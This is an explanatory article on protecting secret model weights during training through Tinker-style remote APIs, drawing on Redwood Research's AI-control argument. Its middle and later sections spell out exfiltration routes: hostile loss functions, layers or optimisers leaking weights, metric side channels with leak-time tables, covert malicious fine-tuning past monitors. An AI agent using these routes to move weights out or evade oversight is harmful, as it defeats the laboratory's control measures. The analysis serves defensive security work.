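Tinker's users can download and share the weights they train, since Thinking Machines did not build Tinker to hide weights from them. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes three kinds of checkpoint. The first contains the full training state, including Adam's averages, the second contains only what the server needs to generate text, and the third is a downloadable checkpoint for use outside Tinker. *Downloading Weights* shows how to download the second kind too, as an archive containing the LoRA adapter (the trained matrices **A** and **B**) and its settings. Users can also publish a checkpoint for other Tinker customers and, according to Thinking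 Machines, upload the first or third kind as an adapter to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

For most models on Tinker, this reveals nothing secret, since anyone can already download the base weights. Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released on 5 November 2026, was an exception. The company offered training through Tinker but kept the weights closed until outside safety tests were complete. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) states that users would be able to download their checkpoints only once the base weights were public, which the company planned for the following week. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) had argued for staged releases because nobody can take back an open model. Tinker has therefore served, at least briefly, as an interface to secret weights.

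A laboratory that used such an interface internally would want to do the same permanently, for every kind of checkpoint, including adapters. Adapters are useless without the base model, but the server calculates them from the secret weights, so an attacker could choose unusual training examples, download the resulting adapters and learn something about the layers they modify. Tinker can encrypt an export for up to ten recipients that the user names, which protects honest customers' files in transit. In a laboratory, a thief could name their own key, and the encryption would prevent a gate from inspecting the contents.

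### How much research fits through the calls?

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, made the main security argument for this design in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security*. Redwood estimates, as an informed guess, that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do so with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. Such a script can save a copy of the weights to disk, and its author, whether a person or an AI agent, can then move them out in pieces or run the model without any logging. Replacing this access with a set of remote calls removes these opportunities.

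Redwood Research thinks it plausible that most research at these companies could be done without access to the weights of powerful models. Researchers could use the remote calls to study reinforcement learning and how training changes a model's personality. The main exception is research on a model's internals, which requires direct access to them. Thinking Machines gave Redwood early access to Tinker in return for bug reports, but Redwood's reasoning doesn't depend on how well Tinker works.

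An attacker with a researcher's account could still misuse the model through permitted calls. Redwood Research gives the example of covert malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model to behave badly without the monitors noticing, and is unsure whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

The log probabilities also help an attacker more than the single token returned by the inference server described earlier. Carlini and colleagues used log probabilities to recover a model's last layer. For a model 16,384 numbers wide with a vocabulary of 200,000, their attack would need about 3.3 billion log probabilities, which is how many an attacker gets by training on 205 batches of 16 million tokens. The last layer would contain only about 0.3% of this model's trillion weights, but they attacked services that only answered queries. Someone who can also train the model can make a change and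 measure its effect. There seems to be no published experiment on how much of a secret model an attacker could reconstruct this way.

How much the boundary slows training is also uncertain. Redwood Research points out that each step needs a couple of network round trips, but that a shared service can save money by batching several researchers' work. Thinking Machines' figures for custom loss functions are useful, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same training run with and without the boundary.

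### Checking a computation before running it

Researchers who invent layers or optimisers need more than a fixed list of calls. They could instead describe the new computation in a restricted language and submit it to the part of the trainer that holds the weights. That part would check that every operation is on an approved list and that all array sizes match, then run the computation without access to files or the network. This may not add much work for researchers, because frameworks such as Google's JAX already turn a Python function into a graph of simple operations. The restriction would exclude hand-written accelerator code, which some researchers use to make a new layer fast enough to be worth testing.

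Chrome does something similar when its graphics process checks the small programs that web pages supply, and researchers still find critical bugs there, which shows how hard it is to build a checker. A checker in a trainer could confirm that a computation stays within its own memory, but unlike Chrome's, it would also have to decide which results may leave, because every useful result depends on the weights.

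Suppose the approved list includes an operation that picks one number out of a matrix, which models need to look up the numbers that represent a token. A hostile loss function could use it to return the first weight as its "loss" on the first step, the second weight on the next, and so on. A hostile layer could encode weights in the scores for the next token, and the attacker could then read them by asking the model for text. A hostile optimiser could copy base weights into adapters, and at the rank and matrix size above, 128 exported adapters would hold all of them.

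One defence is to mark every value calculated from the weights as secret and allow only a few functions, written by the security team, to turn secret values into releasable ones. These functions might calculate the average loss over a batch or the overall size of the gradients. Researchers could then write any optimiser, but could report on it only through these functions.

Tinker has moved a little in this direction. In version 0.38.0, users can register some custom loss functions for the server to run in a single pass, avoiding the extra forward pass. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* doesn't explain what the server checks before it runs one. The change would matter a great deal for a secret model. When trusted code calculates 16 million log probabilities, they reveal only what the model predicts. If submitted code could fill the same 64 MB with arbitrary numbers, it could send out the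 whole 2 TB in 31,250 steps, or about three and a half days at ten seconds a step.

### Reviewing and signing the code

A laboratory could keep its existing trainer and let only reviewed, signed code run beside the weights, as the SL5 draft standard proposes for its Weight Enclaves. Researchers could still write any layer or optimiser, including fast accelerator code, but would have to wait for approval.

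Researchers could wait a long time for review. If 100 researchers each made five changes a day, and each change took 15 minutes to review, each day's reviews would take 125 hours, or the full working day of about 16 people. Following RAND's advice that two people approve changes to sensitive code would double that. Hurried reviewers approve changes they haven't understood, and an insider can exploit this by spreading a leak over several innocent-looking changes. The person who put the backdoor in xz first spent about two years earning trust.

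The signature must also cover more than the researcher's own files. A reviewed program can do something different if its settings name another function to call or another folder to read, so the settings need either a signature or strict limits. Libraries need signatures too, and nobody can review all of PyTorch for each release. Review therefore suits a final training run, whose code may stay the same for weeks, much better than it suits daily experiments.

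### Locking a job to one model

A trainer's counterpart to Site Isolation would let researchers run any code, but only in processes restricted to a less valuable model. The job scheduler would lock each process to one model before any of the researcher's code ran, and the lock would last until the process exited. The process's requests for weights would have no field for a model name. The storage server would look up the lock and send the matching file.

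Redwood Research lists several kinds of work that would suit this arrangement. Engineers who make training faster can usually test their changes on an early checkpoint of a large model, before it has learned much. Research on pre-training and new optimisers mostly uses small models. Research on quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, might need the final model, because results from an earlier checkpoint may not carry over.

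If a company releases a checkpoint to its researchers after 5% of a training run, someone who steals it and knows the training method can skip that 5% of the computation. The checkpoint also reveals the model's structure. This design does little to protect research ideas, because the attacker can read all the code that colleagues share in the free area.

The difficulty comes when an experiment succeeds and the researcher wants to try it on the best model, because the new code must then enter the protected area, where someone has to review it or a checker has to accept it. A laboratory would therefore probably combine these designs, with open access to small models, remote calls for fine-tuning large ones, and review for the few changes that reach the main training run. There should be far fewer changes to review than experiments, since most experiments fail.

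### Leaks through metrics and checkpoints

A metric is just a number that a program sends to a chart. If a researcher's code can calculate it freely beside the weights, it can be a weight. How quickly a model could leak depends on how many such numbers the trainer lets out. These examples assume 2 TB of weights and ten-second steps:

| What leaves at each step | Amount | Time to copy the weights |
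| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 metrics of 4 bytes each | 80 bytes | 7,900 years |
| 250 metrics | 1 KB | 630 years |
| Detailed charts for every layer, with a million numbers | 4 MB | 58 days |
| One number for each token | 64 MB | 3.6 days |

RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour, which was far too strict for a public inference server, would suit many training runs. It allows about 277 four-byte numbers every ten seconds, more than most people can follow on a chart. But the limit has to apply to the combined output of all jobs that can read a given model. If 500 jobs each had their own allowance, together they could send out 2 TB of weights in 14 months, or in about six weeks if the attacker compressed them tenfold.

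Limits on type and size would also help. The trusted part could accept only named metrics with one number each and refuse text, pictures and files, any of which can hide a lot of data. Rounding each number to one of 256 levels would reduce it from four bytes to one. The trusted part should also calculate the common metrics itself, so that researchers need permission only for unusual ones. Error messages need the same limits as metrics, because a Python program that crashes can print the data it was processing.

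Saving a checkpoint is more dangerous because one permitted request produces a complete copy of the weights. Tinker's `save_state` returns only the checkpoint's location, which is the right model for a laboratory, provided that only the weight-holding part can read the storage. The laboratory would have to leave out the command that uploads checkpoints to Hugging Face. A separate request, approved by two people, could cover the rare cases in which weights have to leave. Old copies are also a risk, so a laboratory could make every checkpoint expire by default, whereas Tinker keeps a checkpoint until the user deletes it unless the user has set an expiry time.

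PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format uses pickle, so a hostile file can run code in whichever process loads it. The part that holds the weights should load only checkpoints that it wrote and signed itself, or use a format that contains only numbers.

### Debugging and the pressure for exceptions

Training runs go wrong in ways that a list of approved metrics may not explain. The loss might jump, or one layer might produce numbers too large for the accelerator to represent. A researcher would normally stop the program, inspect the values in that layer and trace them back to the cause. This requires the access that the boundary is meant to remove, and the researcher will probably ask for it while thousands of expensive accelerators sit idle.

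Chrome's plug-ins stayed outside the sandbox for years, and a laboratory's exceptions could persist in the same way. If it grants researchers direct access during one emergency, they may come to rely on it.

Better debugging tools would reduce researchers' need for full access to the weights. For each of 1,000 matrices, a trusted debugger could report the minimum, maximum, average and number of invalid entries. At four bytes per number, the report would be 16 KB, so a researcher could request 25 an hour within RAND's limit. Many faults will also appear in a smaller model, which the researcher can inspect in full. For the remaining faults, researchers could work in RAND's isolated room, where they would have full access but no way to carry the weights out.

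No laboratory appears to have published how often its researchers need to see raw values from its best model, or how often a summary would have been enough. Redwood Research argues that the boundary would be a big improvement even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, because the security team could concentrate on them. This argument holds only if the group stays small, so each grant of access should cover one person and one fault, and expire when the fault is fixed.
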